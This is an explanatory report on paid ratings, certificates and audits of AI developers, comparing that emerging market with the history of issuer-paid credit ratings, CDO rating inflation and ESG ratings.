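# Paid ratings, certificates and audits of AI developers: who pays, what is measured, and what the results show

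## Who rates AI developers, and who pays for the rating

A rating intermediary is an organisation that examines a company and gives others a grade, score, certificate or audit opinion on it. Credit rating agencies do this for borrowers, and testing laboratories for makers of electrical goods. Rating intermediaries now also examine AI developers, the companies that train AI models, and the vendors that build products on those models. Accounting firms report on these companies' security controls, certification bodies issue them certificates, software companies score them for corporate buyers, and nonprofit groups grade them in public.

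Paid certification is much older than AI. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces American examples of certification back to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat. In 1894 an association of fire insurers founded the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. A company that wants to look safe is often the party most willing to pay for a rating, and a rater that depends on such fees has a reason to please the company.

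### Why buyers want a rating

A company that buys access to an AI model can try the product but cannot see how the developer trained the model, who can access the files that hold it, or what internal tests found. The developer knows all this but has reasons, some of them good, to withhold part of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more would not by itself let outsiders judge.

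Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's account of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only an average price. If a good product costs more than that to make, its makers leave the market or lower their quality, and the average price falls further. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger among AI developers, since careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money.

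The ordinary remedies do not work well here. Dranove and Jin note that buyers learn little from experience when they purchase rarely or cannot trace a failure to a defect. Sellers also voluntarily disclose less than theory predicts. In theory, the best seller has a reason to reveal its quality, then so does the second best, and so on until only the worst stay silent. But before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of the fattier salad dressings left the fat content off.

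Even an incomplete rating can help a buyer a good deal. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand decisions to AI systems from a pool that contained some bad ones. In some conditions, they saw each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score. With this partial information, they avoided bad systems well enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems in the pool, though the benefit shrank once bad systems dominated. But the experimenters supplied the score, and no seller had paid for it.

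### One purchase, from questionnaire to signature

A hospital group that wants a chatbot for its staff might start by sending the developer a security questionnaire. *AI vendor risk*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, lists this step first in its account of supplier checks. Buyers tend to ask the same questions, so standard forms exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has one. Its *Listings for OpenAI* page describes the form as a set of yes, no or not-applicable questions with space to justify each answer. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing* (2024) puts OpenAI's business products at Level 1, the level for self-assessment, so the answers are OpenAI's own account of its security.

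So the team asks for documents that an outsider has signed. Developers offer these through a trust centre, a web page where customers can find security and compliance papers. OpenAI asks customers to request its SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over data and systems, and Anthropic takes requests for its reports and certificates through a similar portal. OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* is also listed on a site run by Salesforce, another software vendor. The terms there treat the material as confidential and bind both the reader and the reader's employer, so the public can learn that the report exists but not much about what it contains.

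A hospital group may have hundreds of suppliers and only a small team to read their files. It can subscribe to a vendor risk platform, which is software that collects evidence on suppliers and turns it into a score. Lawyers then settle who is liable for what, and a manager compares the score with the group's threshold before someone signs the contract.

Intermediaries earn money at most steps of this route. The developer pays the accounting firm and the certification body, and may also rent the software behind its trust centre. For example, the payroll company Wagepoint, which is not an AI developer, runs a *Trust Center* on software from Vanta, which sells compliance tools. The buyer pays for the risk platform, and either side may pay an insurer. Of these firms, only the insurer has to pay out when the chatbot causes a loss that the policy covers.

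### Scores, certificates, attestations and audits

| Form | What the buyer gets | Usual issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or grade that allows comparison between companies | Vendor risk platform, rating agency or nonprofit |
| Certification | A statement that a company or product meets a written standard | Certification body |
| Attestation | A formal opinion on claims a company makes about itself | Accounting firm |
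| Audit opinion | Conclusions from an examination of evidence against set requirements | Accounting firm or specialist auditor |
| Accreditation | Approval of the certifier or auditor itself | Accreditation body |

Professions define these terms differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to see how far an organisation meets the requirements. A certificate is a statement that may follow the audit. In that vocabulary, "attestation" covers any such statement, whoever makes it, while accountants use the word only for their own formal opinions. Each of these documents also has a scope, meaning the systems, period and risks it covers. A faultless certificate for a developer's business product may have no bearing on a model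 the developer uses only in-house.

AI researchers use "audit" more loosely still. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. About two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, which explains part of the vagueness. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and as of December 2025 they held that no such auditing existed yet.

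### Who pays, who chooses and who writes the standard

In the rated-party-pays model, known as issuer-pays in credit ratings, the company being rated pays the rater. This is also the common arrangement in AI, where the audited company pays for most third-party algorithmic audits, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). In the buyer-pays model, the users of the rating pay, as subscribers to a consumer magazine do. Insurers can also pay, because they need to know what they are covering. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most AI assessment organisations today. They also list industry-wide levies and funds that a regulator would administer.

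Each source of funding for ratings has a weakness. Philanthropic support is unpredictable, according to *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press. Buyers can avoid paying for a rating by following other buyers' choices, just as a diner can judge a restaurant by its queue instead of buying the guidebook. A rater that depends on money from the companies it rates may go easy on them.

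There is an argument for having the rated company pay. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares two markets that differ only in who buys the certificate. When sellers buy it, only those with good products do so, and buyers can learn something even from a missing certificate. When buyers pay, they learn nothing unless they order a check, and the certifier earns most when buyers are unsure, so it has a reason to set prices that keep them unsure. The market is therefore more transparent when sellers pay. But the model assumes that the certifier always reports truthfully, which is the main point in dispute about paid ratings. Which arrangement is better also depends on the goal. *Product quality and third-party certification in potential lemons markets* (2020) models a seller who decides how much to invest in quality, and the seller makes more effort when buyers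 purchase the certification.

The power to choose a rater is separate from the power to pay it. Even when a contract fixes the fee regardless of the verdict, an auditor may expect to lose the next contract if the verdict is unwelcome. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the prospect of being selected again gives auditors chosen by the audited company a reason to be lenient, and those appointed by a public body a reason to do good work. Even assessors who take no money can feel this pressure, because developers decide who gets access to their next model.

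Companies that can choose their rater can also engage in ratings shopping, approaching several raters and using only the most favourable result. This inflates published scores even if every rater is honest. Suppose a developer's true score is 70, and two unbiased raters are each equally likely, independently, to give it 60 or 80. If the developer publishes the better result, the public sees 80 three times out of four, and the published scores average 75.

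Whoever writes the standard holds a third kind of power, and for many certificates this is neither the payer nor the rater. ISO, for example, explains in *How much does a certification cost* that it does not certify anyone and has no authority over the certification bodies that assess companies against its standards. In other cases, one organisation both writes the standard and rates against it, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary expressly allows. The risk is that it will write a standard that suits its own interests. *Certification Design with Common Values* models a certifier that designs its own test for profit, and shows that the certifier prefers a test that gives buyers less information than a regulator would want them to have.

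### Risk to the customer and risk to the public

The hospital group worries about risks to itself as a customer, such as leaked patient records, outages and lawsuits. An AI model can also harm members of the public who never bought it, for instance when criminals use it in a cyberattack or when its operators lose control of it. Stein and colleagues say such harms fall on "unconsenting third parties".

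Most of the paperwork in the purchase concerns the first kind of risk. OpenAI's SOC 2 examination looked at controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy in its programming interface and business products, which are sensible things for a customer to check. Finding out whether the model helps someone design a pathogen would take a different examination. Brundage and colleagues find that conventional security audits are mature and widespread across the industry, while outside scrutiny of AI-specific matters, such as the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), remains far less developed. The two kinds of risk overlap, since server security that protects customer data may also prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

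Market incentives to correct the imbalance are weak, because a buyer who pays for better information about leaks gets the benefit, whereas better information about misuse mostly benefits strangers. Insurance closes only part of the gap. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that it will mainly address risks of legal liability. A rating can therefore describe the customer's risk accurately without covering the public's, in which case it is not a measure of overall safety.

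### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Paid ratings can produce three results. The first is checklist compliance, in which the developer does what the rater checks without reducing the underlying risk, for example by writing an incident plan but never rehearsing it. The second is a rating biased by a conflict of interest, because the rater depends on someone with a stake in the outcome. The third is a safety signal, which is a result that a safe developer is much more likely to receive than an unsafe one.

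How much a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence depends on how often weak developers fail to get it, as an invented example shows. A buyer believes that 70% of developers are sound, and 95% of the sound ones get a certain certificate. Out of 1,000 developers, then, 665 sound ones hold it. If 80% of the 300 weak developers also get it, 665 of the 905 holders are sound, so the certificate raises the buyer's confidence in a developer from 70% to about 73%. If only 20% of the weak developers get it, 665 of the 725 holders are sound, and the buyer's confidence rises to about 92%. Raters have little reason to advertise how often weak developers fail.

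A missing certificate is also informative. With the lenient rater, 35 sound and 60 weak developers go without one, so the buyer's confidence that an uncertified developer is sound drops to about 37%. With the strict rater, it drops to about 13%. These figures assume that every developer applied. If half of the sound developers relied on their reputation and did not apply, while 80% of the weak ones still got certified, only about 58% of certificate holders would be sound, and a certificate would be a mild warning. Something similar has happened with website privacy seals. In 2006 Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. According to Dranove and Jin's summary, Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe's failure to verify much.

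Checklist compliance and conflict of interest both let weak developers pass, so the pass rate alone cannot show which is the cause. A backcheck can distinguish them by using a second, independent measurement to test whether the auditor reported truthfully. If the two measurements conflict, the auditor is suspect. If they agree and the harm happens anyway, the fault probably lies in what the standard required the auditor to measure. A developer can also be sound on data leaks but weak on misuse. If a certificate is equally common among developers that are strong and weak on misuse, a buyer who was 70% confident that a developer was sound on misuse should still be 70% confident after seeing the certificate.

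### Five questions for any rating

The same questions apply to a bond rating, a factory inspection and a certificate for an AI developer:

1. Who pays for the rating?
2. Who chooses the rater?
3. What does the rater measure, and whose risk does that cover?
4. Who checks the rater?
5. What does the rater lose by being wrong?

Checks on raters are patchy. ISO lets each certification body decide whether to seek accreditation, according to *How to become a certification body*. Some American motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to the garages that inspect exhaust emissions, which works as long as someone trustworthy runs the testers. For AI assurance, Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, complaints procedures and published disciplinary outcomes. Publishing a rater's conflicts of interest is a weaker remedy than it looks. Dranove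 and Jin cite research in which people didn't discount conflicted advice enough. The research also suggests that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict.

The usual answer to the last question is reputation. It disciplines a rater only if the people who choose raters want strict ones, and a garage known for easy passes may gain customers. Bouvard and Levy (2018) show in a model that concern for reputation can even lead a certifier to supply poorer information. In their model, competition between certifiers helps when a seller can approach only one, but makes matters worse when a seller can hold several certificates at once. AI developers do hold several, though usually for different standards. Where reputation fails, the rater needs to face some other risk, such as losing its licence, being sued or, if it is an insurer, paying out on a claim.

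## Credit ratings: what changed when issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors for about sixty years before they began charging borrowers, so economists can compare ratings from before and after the change. A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. The Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and each step, such as from A to A+, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative grade, or junk.

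### From rating manuals to issuers' fees

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railway bonds. Three competitors had joined him by 1924, and all of them sold manuals of ratings to investors, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. In 1936 the American bank regulator barred banks from holding bonds that these manuals classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators later tied their rules to ratings.

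In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold against their bonds. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Over the next 25 years it recognised four more without publishing any criteria, but mergers brought the number back to three.

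By then the agencies were charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. Moody's began in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Ratings are easy to pass on without paying, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) adds that an agency working for the issuer could see unpublished figures, whereas the old manuals were based on public data. By 2011 issuers were paying for 99% of the outstanding ratings from SEC-recognised agencies. In 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed for most corporate bonds, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

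Compulsory ratings also changed what issuers were paying for. Thomas McGuire, who led the rating practice at Moody's, warned the SEC about this in a 1995 speech quoted in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023). He argued that as long as issuers are buying credibility with investors, an agency has to keep investors' trust, which offsets the pressure from fees. Once a rule requires the rating, issuers are buying "a license from a government", which an agency can keep selling even after investors stop trusting its ratings. Investors' interests change too, because a bank that may hold less capital against a AAA bond has its own reason to want that rating.

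### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which gave economists a natural experiment. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. S&P's ratings then rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the rise, since Moody's rated the same ones. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that brought higher fees or had lower credit quality, where Jiang and colleagues expected the conflict of interest to be strongest.

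The rise in ratings looks like bias, but it could also have happened because issuers began showing S&P good news that they had kept private. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for the second explanation. It finds that issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became more accurate and timely about defaults than investor-paid ones.

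Agencies may have both learned more from borrowers and graded them more leniently. A borrower with weak public figures gains most from either a private briefing or a lenient grade, so the pattern across bonds does not clearly separate the two explanations. The switch to issuer payment raised ratings, but it is much less clear whether it made them worse, at least for ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s.

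### Why structured finance raised the stakes

In structured finance, a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes losses first, so the top one can be much safer than a typical loan in the pool. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such product. In the 2000s, many CDOs held tranches of earlier deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit.

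Unlike a manufacturer, which has only one set of accounts to show the agencies, a CDO's designer can alter the deal until it earns the desired grades. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how this worked. Banks had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The sale usually depended on each tranche getting a minimum grade. If the bank and the agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

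The clients were also few and large. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers, the banks that put the deals together, accounted for 80% of the business. The SEC also found that an agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating. An agency that refused a AAA could therefore lose the fee for that deal and a good part of its future income. Moody's profits had tripled between 2002 and 2006, so there was a lot of income to lose.

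Companies that sold ordinary bonds had less power over the agencies than CDO sellers did. Moody's and S&P could use published accounts to rate corporate bonds, and they rated essentially every taxable one on the American public market, whether or not the issuer paid. CDO sellers could stop an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Many buyers did not want strict grades either. A bank with $100 million of mortgage securities needed $1.6 million in capital if they were rated AA or better, and $4 million if they were rated lower.

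### Ratings shopping with honest raters

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the damage became so visible only in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009 that this was because the products had become more complex. In their model, issuers shop among unbiased agencies. The agencies' forecasts for a simple bond nearly agree, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. Forecasts for a complex product vary more, and the most favourable one is further above the truth.

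Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. About two thirds of ratings then fall within a notch of the right answer. If an issuer always publishes the best of the three ratings, its bonds will be overrated by an average of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, notches, which is the expected value of the highest of the three errors.

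| Agencies approached | Average overrating if errors are about one notch | Average overrating if errors are about two notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 |

Issuers gain less from shopping for ratings when agencies make the same mistakes. If the agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overrating from shopping among three agencies drops from 0.85 to about 0.60 notches. Agencies that use similar models and data may have correlated errors, but then they can all be wrong together.

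Investors could correct for shopping by subtracting 0.85 notches if they knew that the issuer had approached three agencies, but they usually do not know this. Bolton and colleagues quote a president of Moody's complaining that the market never learns which agencies saw a deal and were not hired. Even with the right correction, investors would be less well informed than if they saw all three ratings. The highest of three ratings varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.75 notches, compared with 0.58 for the average of all three.

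### When a rater trades reputation for fees

Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. The agency receives a private signal that is correct with probability *e*, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency gives a high rating and the investment later defaults, the agency loses reputation worth *R*.

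When an agency's signal is bad, the investment is bad with probability *e*, and a bad investment defaults with probability *p*. A false high rating therefore costs the agency *e* × *p* × *R* on average, where *R* is the cost of a damaged reputation, and inflating the rating is profitable whenever the fee is larger than that. As an invented example, suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time, and a damaged reputation costs $5 million. The expected cost of a false rating is then $1 million, so inflating for a $600,000 fee would lose money. In a boom, when rising house prices keep weak borrowers afloat, the default rate might fall to 10%. The expected cost would then drop to $400,000, and inflating for the same fee would be profitable.

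Booms do further harm in the model because they bring in more investors who take ratings at face value. The issuer can charge these investors more for a highly rated product, so a high rating is worth more to it. Ratings are also more inflated for large and repeat issuers, because the agency has more fees to lose. Better credit models make it more likely that a false rating will end in a default that embarrasses the agency, but they also make its ratings more valuable to sell, so they may not reduce rating inflation.

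A second agency gives investors another opinion, but it also lets the issuer shop for a more favorable rating, and over a wide range of assumptions the market works less well with two agencies than with one. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating, which removes the reward for inflating it, and that every rating an issuer requests be made public, which ends open shopping. They also recommend oversight of rating methods, because an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work hard.

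### What happened inside the CDO ratings

Griffin and Tang studied how one of the three large agencies rated 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, instead of relying on the agencies' emails. The best-known evidence against the agencies is an email in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". That email is a poor basis for judgment because, as Griffin and Tang point out, the SEC had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

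For each deal, Griffin and Tang compared the share that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that actually received that rating. The model seemed ordinary enough, since its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation they built. But the correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual one was only 0.49. The agency had adjusted the model's results by hand, upward in 84% of cases, and the adjustments raised the AAA share by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

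The agency raised the AAA share most for the deals that its model rated weakest. In the fifth of deals with the lowest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. Neither an experienced manager nor insurance on the deal, either of which might justify overruling the model, explained the pattern. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which one would not expect if the analysts had been adding real knowledge. The agency also departed from its published standards. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only its default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

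This evidence fits a conflict of interest, though incompetence could explain some of it. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), by the same two economists, makes incompetence a weaker explanation. It compares two departments of a single agency, one that rated new deals and one that monitored old ones. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions, and the deals that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded. The agency could have used the monitoring department's assumptions as something close to a backcheck on new ratings, but it does not seem to have done so.

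Economists disagree about how much of the ratings inflation came from issuers shopping for the most lenient agency. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which is consistent with shopping. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The two agencies often disagreed about the underlying assets but still approved AAA tranches of the same size, because each adjusted its result upward when the other was more lenient. Perhaps issuers shopped mainly in the lower tranches, while at the top, where many buyers insisted on two ratings, the agencies matched each other.

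### Two kinds of competitor

Becker and Milbourn used the growth of Fitch to test whether more competition improves corporate bond ratings, as legislators had long hoped. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where it grew, ratings from S&P and Moody's went up, were less informative about bond yields, and predicted default less well. In one specification, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

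*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the result because Fitch did not enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this problem. If Fitch had done well in industries where default was hard to foresee, accounting ratios should also have predicted default badly there, and they did not. Shopping does not explain the result either, since the bonds that Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from S&P and Moody's. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the likelier explanation. An agency stays honest to protect its future income, and a strong competitor leaves it less income to protect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds a similar pattern for governments, whose ratings from S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained market share, although closer regulation weakened such effects.

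Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that sells its ratings to investors, had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, studied how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones began to cover firms that S&P already rated. The sample included 588 such firms between 1999 and 2011. Xia measured how closely S&P's ratings followed each firm's probability of default, which a standard model estimates from share prices and debts. According to a CFA Institute digest of the study, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began its coverage.

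S&P seems to have reacted only when Egan-Jones gave the lower rating. Egan-Jones did not choose its firms at random, so other changes at those firms might explain part of the improvement, but they would not easily explain this one-sided reaction. It seems more likely that S&P was afraid of being embarrassed by Egan-Jones.

The evidence does not show that investors should pay for all ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, and Fitch less strict than Egan-Jones and at best equally accurate, so the payment model alone does not predict quality. Investors can also want inflated ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which helps clients who want the extra income without the extra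 capital that a low rating would require. Copying also remains a problem. In a model by Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, investor-paid agencies are more accurate, but other investors benefit from their work without paying, which keeps the agencies from taking over the market. Egan-Jones may have been more useful as a check on S&P than it would be as a replacement.

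### The case for letting issuers pay

From June 2007 the ratings of structured products collapsed, and more than 11,000 of the downgrades were of securities rated AAA. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds also paid the same agencies, but those ratings held up far better, so issuer payment alone cannot be enough to cause such a collapse. Corporate issuers were numerous and published accounts, and the agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults.

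Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defends the issuer-pays model and argues that even the mortgage ratings were informative. Mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years. The agencies therefore ranked the securities roughly correctly but badly underestimated their default risk. Capital rules and investment mandates depend on the level of risk, so a correct ranking does not protect a pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds if those bonds default.

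Lucas, a former analyst at Moody's and UBS, presents evidence that is harder for critics of issuer fees to explain. New issues of subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had practically no new fees to win in that market, yet its ratings stayed far too high. In April 2008 analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in the main subprime indices would lose some or all of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. By July UBS had named 257 bonds that it expected to be wiped out, and all of them were. At the time, S&P rated 39 of them investment grade.

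Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to judge credit, after decades in which issuers' fees gave the company little reason to maintain it. But S&P may also have moved slowly because downgrades meant admitting error and the regulated investors who held the bonds did not want them. The fees may still be to blame for the original ratings, because the agency made its upward adjustments to CDOs while there was plenty of business to win. The episode does suggest that banning issuer fees would not quickly produce good analysts.

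### What the reforms achieved

Congress opened the industry to new agencies in 2006. Newcomers needed a way to attract issuers, and a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that Lucas cites found that in most parts of structured finance they tended to give higher grades than the three large agencies. In 2008, SEC examiners reported shortcomings at all three. That same year, New York's attorney general made the three agencies charge for their preliminary reviews of mortgage deals, so that a strict agency would be paid even if the bank then hired another. Banks responded by not asking strict agencies for reviews.

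Rule 17g-5, which the SEC amended in 2010, requires issuers of structured products to share their data with agencies they have not hired, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. Lucas thinks it has most likely produced no such ratings. GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* called the rule a "damp squib", though it noted an occasional public dispute over a controversial deal. Analysing a CDO and monitoring it for years is expensive, and the rule gave nobody a reason to pay for the work.

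The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by removing ratings from federal financial regulation, which reduced the demand for ratings as licences. It also told the SEC to set up a system for assigning agencies to structured products, so that issuers could no longer choose. Bush criticises the SEC for never setting one up. Mandel replies that agencies with guaranteed work would have little reason to do it well. An Indian experiment with randomly assigned pollution auditors offers evidence on this question. The European Union let issuers keep paying for ratings but required issuers of some structured products to change agencies periodically and obtain two ratings.

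Recognition by the SEC still matters. Egan-Jones (2026) announced that the commission declined in August 2026 to register it for ratings of asset-backed and government securities. S&P paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its pre-crisis ratings, eight years after those ratings failed. The settlement included no finding of fraud.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

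The market for assessing AI developers resembles structured finance more than corporate bonds. There are only a few leading developers, so losing one would cut an assessor's possible business substantially. The models are complex and the testing methods are new, so honest assessors may well disagree, which makes it profitable for developers to shop for a favourable assessment. A developer can also limit what an uninvited assessor finds out by refusing access, much as a CDO seller could withhold data. No general rule yet requires buyers to choose only highly rated models. If governments required an approved audit before a model could be sold, McGuire's warning about licences would apply.

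The largest difference from credit ratings is that AI assessors have no equivalent of a default record. Missed bond payments are public and dated, and an agency that rates thousands of bonds will see enough of them for its ratings to be judged. Bond prices also give investors a separate daily measure of credit risk, which is how outsiders could tell in 2008 that S&P's ratings were lagging. Nobody has agreed on what would count as a default in AI safety, and the worst outcomes may be too rare to judge assessors by. In the reputation model of Bolton and colleagues, even a modest fee outweighs the risk of giving a false rating when the chance of being caught is small. ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, have a similar difficulty. The company AIUC ties its certificate to insurance, which is one attempt to supply the missing penalty for false ratings.

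Confidentiality makes it even harder to build a record of whether ratings were right. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency that issues both public and private ratings, reports that they are about equally stable, at 96% and 96.1% on its own measure. But a stable rating can still be wrong, and outsiders can check only if they see both the ratings and what happened afterwards. Confidential SOC 2 reports are hard to check for the same reason.

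Credit rating agencies now rate the debt of companies that build AI. According to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, SpaceX, whose business includes AI, sought $20 billion from bond investors in June 2026. It was making losses and was rated Baa1 by Moody's, BBB+ by S&P and BBB by Fitch. All three ratings are investment grade, though Fitch's is one notch below the other two. Some bonds backed by data centres have received AAA ratings, including one that depends on a single building in Illinois. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once the two AI companies had listed their shares.

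These ratings estimate how likely lenders are to be repaid. A developer with large cash reserves could therefore earn a good rating while releasing a dangerous model, and heavy computing bills could give a careful developer a poor one. An accident would affect the rating only if the developer had to pay for enough of the damage to threaten its ability to repay its debts.

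## ESG ratings: disagreement and the reward for disclosure

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grade companies on matters that credit ratings mostly leave out, such as pollution, working conditions and the independence of the board. They began in the 1980s as a service for specialised investors, including religious organisations. Banks, insurers and fund managers now use them too. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) reports that investors' spending on ESG ratings grew from $200 million in 2014 to $500 million in 2018. By 2022 there were more than 140 raters worldwide, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

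Like AI safety, ESG performance has no agreed definition, and there is no test of ESG ratings as clear as a missed bond payment is for credit ratings. A rating may describe how much environmental and social problems threaten a company's profits, or how much the company harms other people. A company whose chemical plant pollutes a river in a country with weak courts could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Raters draw on policies, outcomes and public controversies. Policies are usually the easiest to find because companies publish them.

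### Conflicts of interest when investors pay

Investors pay for most ESG ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) points out that companies therefore cannot shop for a lenient rater as bond issuers can. But raters also have other customers. MSCI uses its ESG data to build stock market indices, and Sustainalytics sells advice and research. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, which now governs ESG raters, also recognises a model in which companies pay for their own ratings.

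Credit rating agencies have also moved into ESG ratings. In 2019 Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM. Many of the companies that these two raters graded were already paying the new owners for credit ratings. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that the two raters gave these clients higher ESG ratings after the takeovers. To account for the possibility that the clients had improved, the study used the consensus of three other raters as a benchmark, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

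The higher ratings helped clients issue more green bonds and helped the agencies keep their credit-rating business. Li and colleagues report that these ratings were also less informative about later ESG news. This makes it less likely that the ratings were higher because Moody's and S&P had useful private knowledge about their clients, since such knowledge should have made the ratings better predictors.

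A rater can also favour a company that pays nothing for its ESG rating, if the two have a large shareholder in common. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that when a change in the rater's ownership creates such a link, the rater upgrades the company while other raters leave its score unchanged. Part of the increase comes from favourable but unimportant information that passes through the common owner, according to the paper's abstract. Linked companies with high ratings often performed worse afterwards.

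### Six raters and 924 companies

Conflicts of interest explain only some of the differences between ESG ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies from six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ratings and 0.30 for governance ratings.

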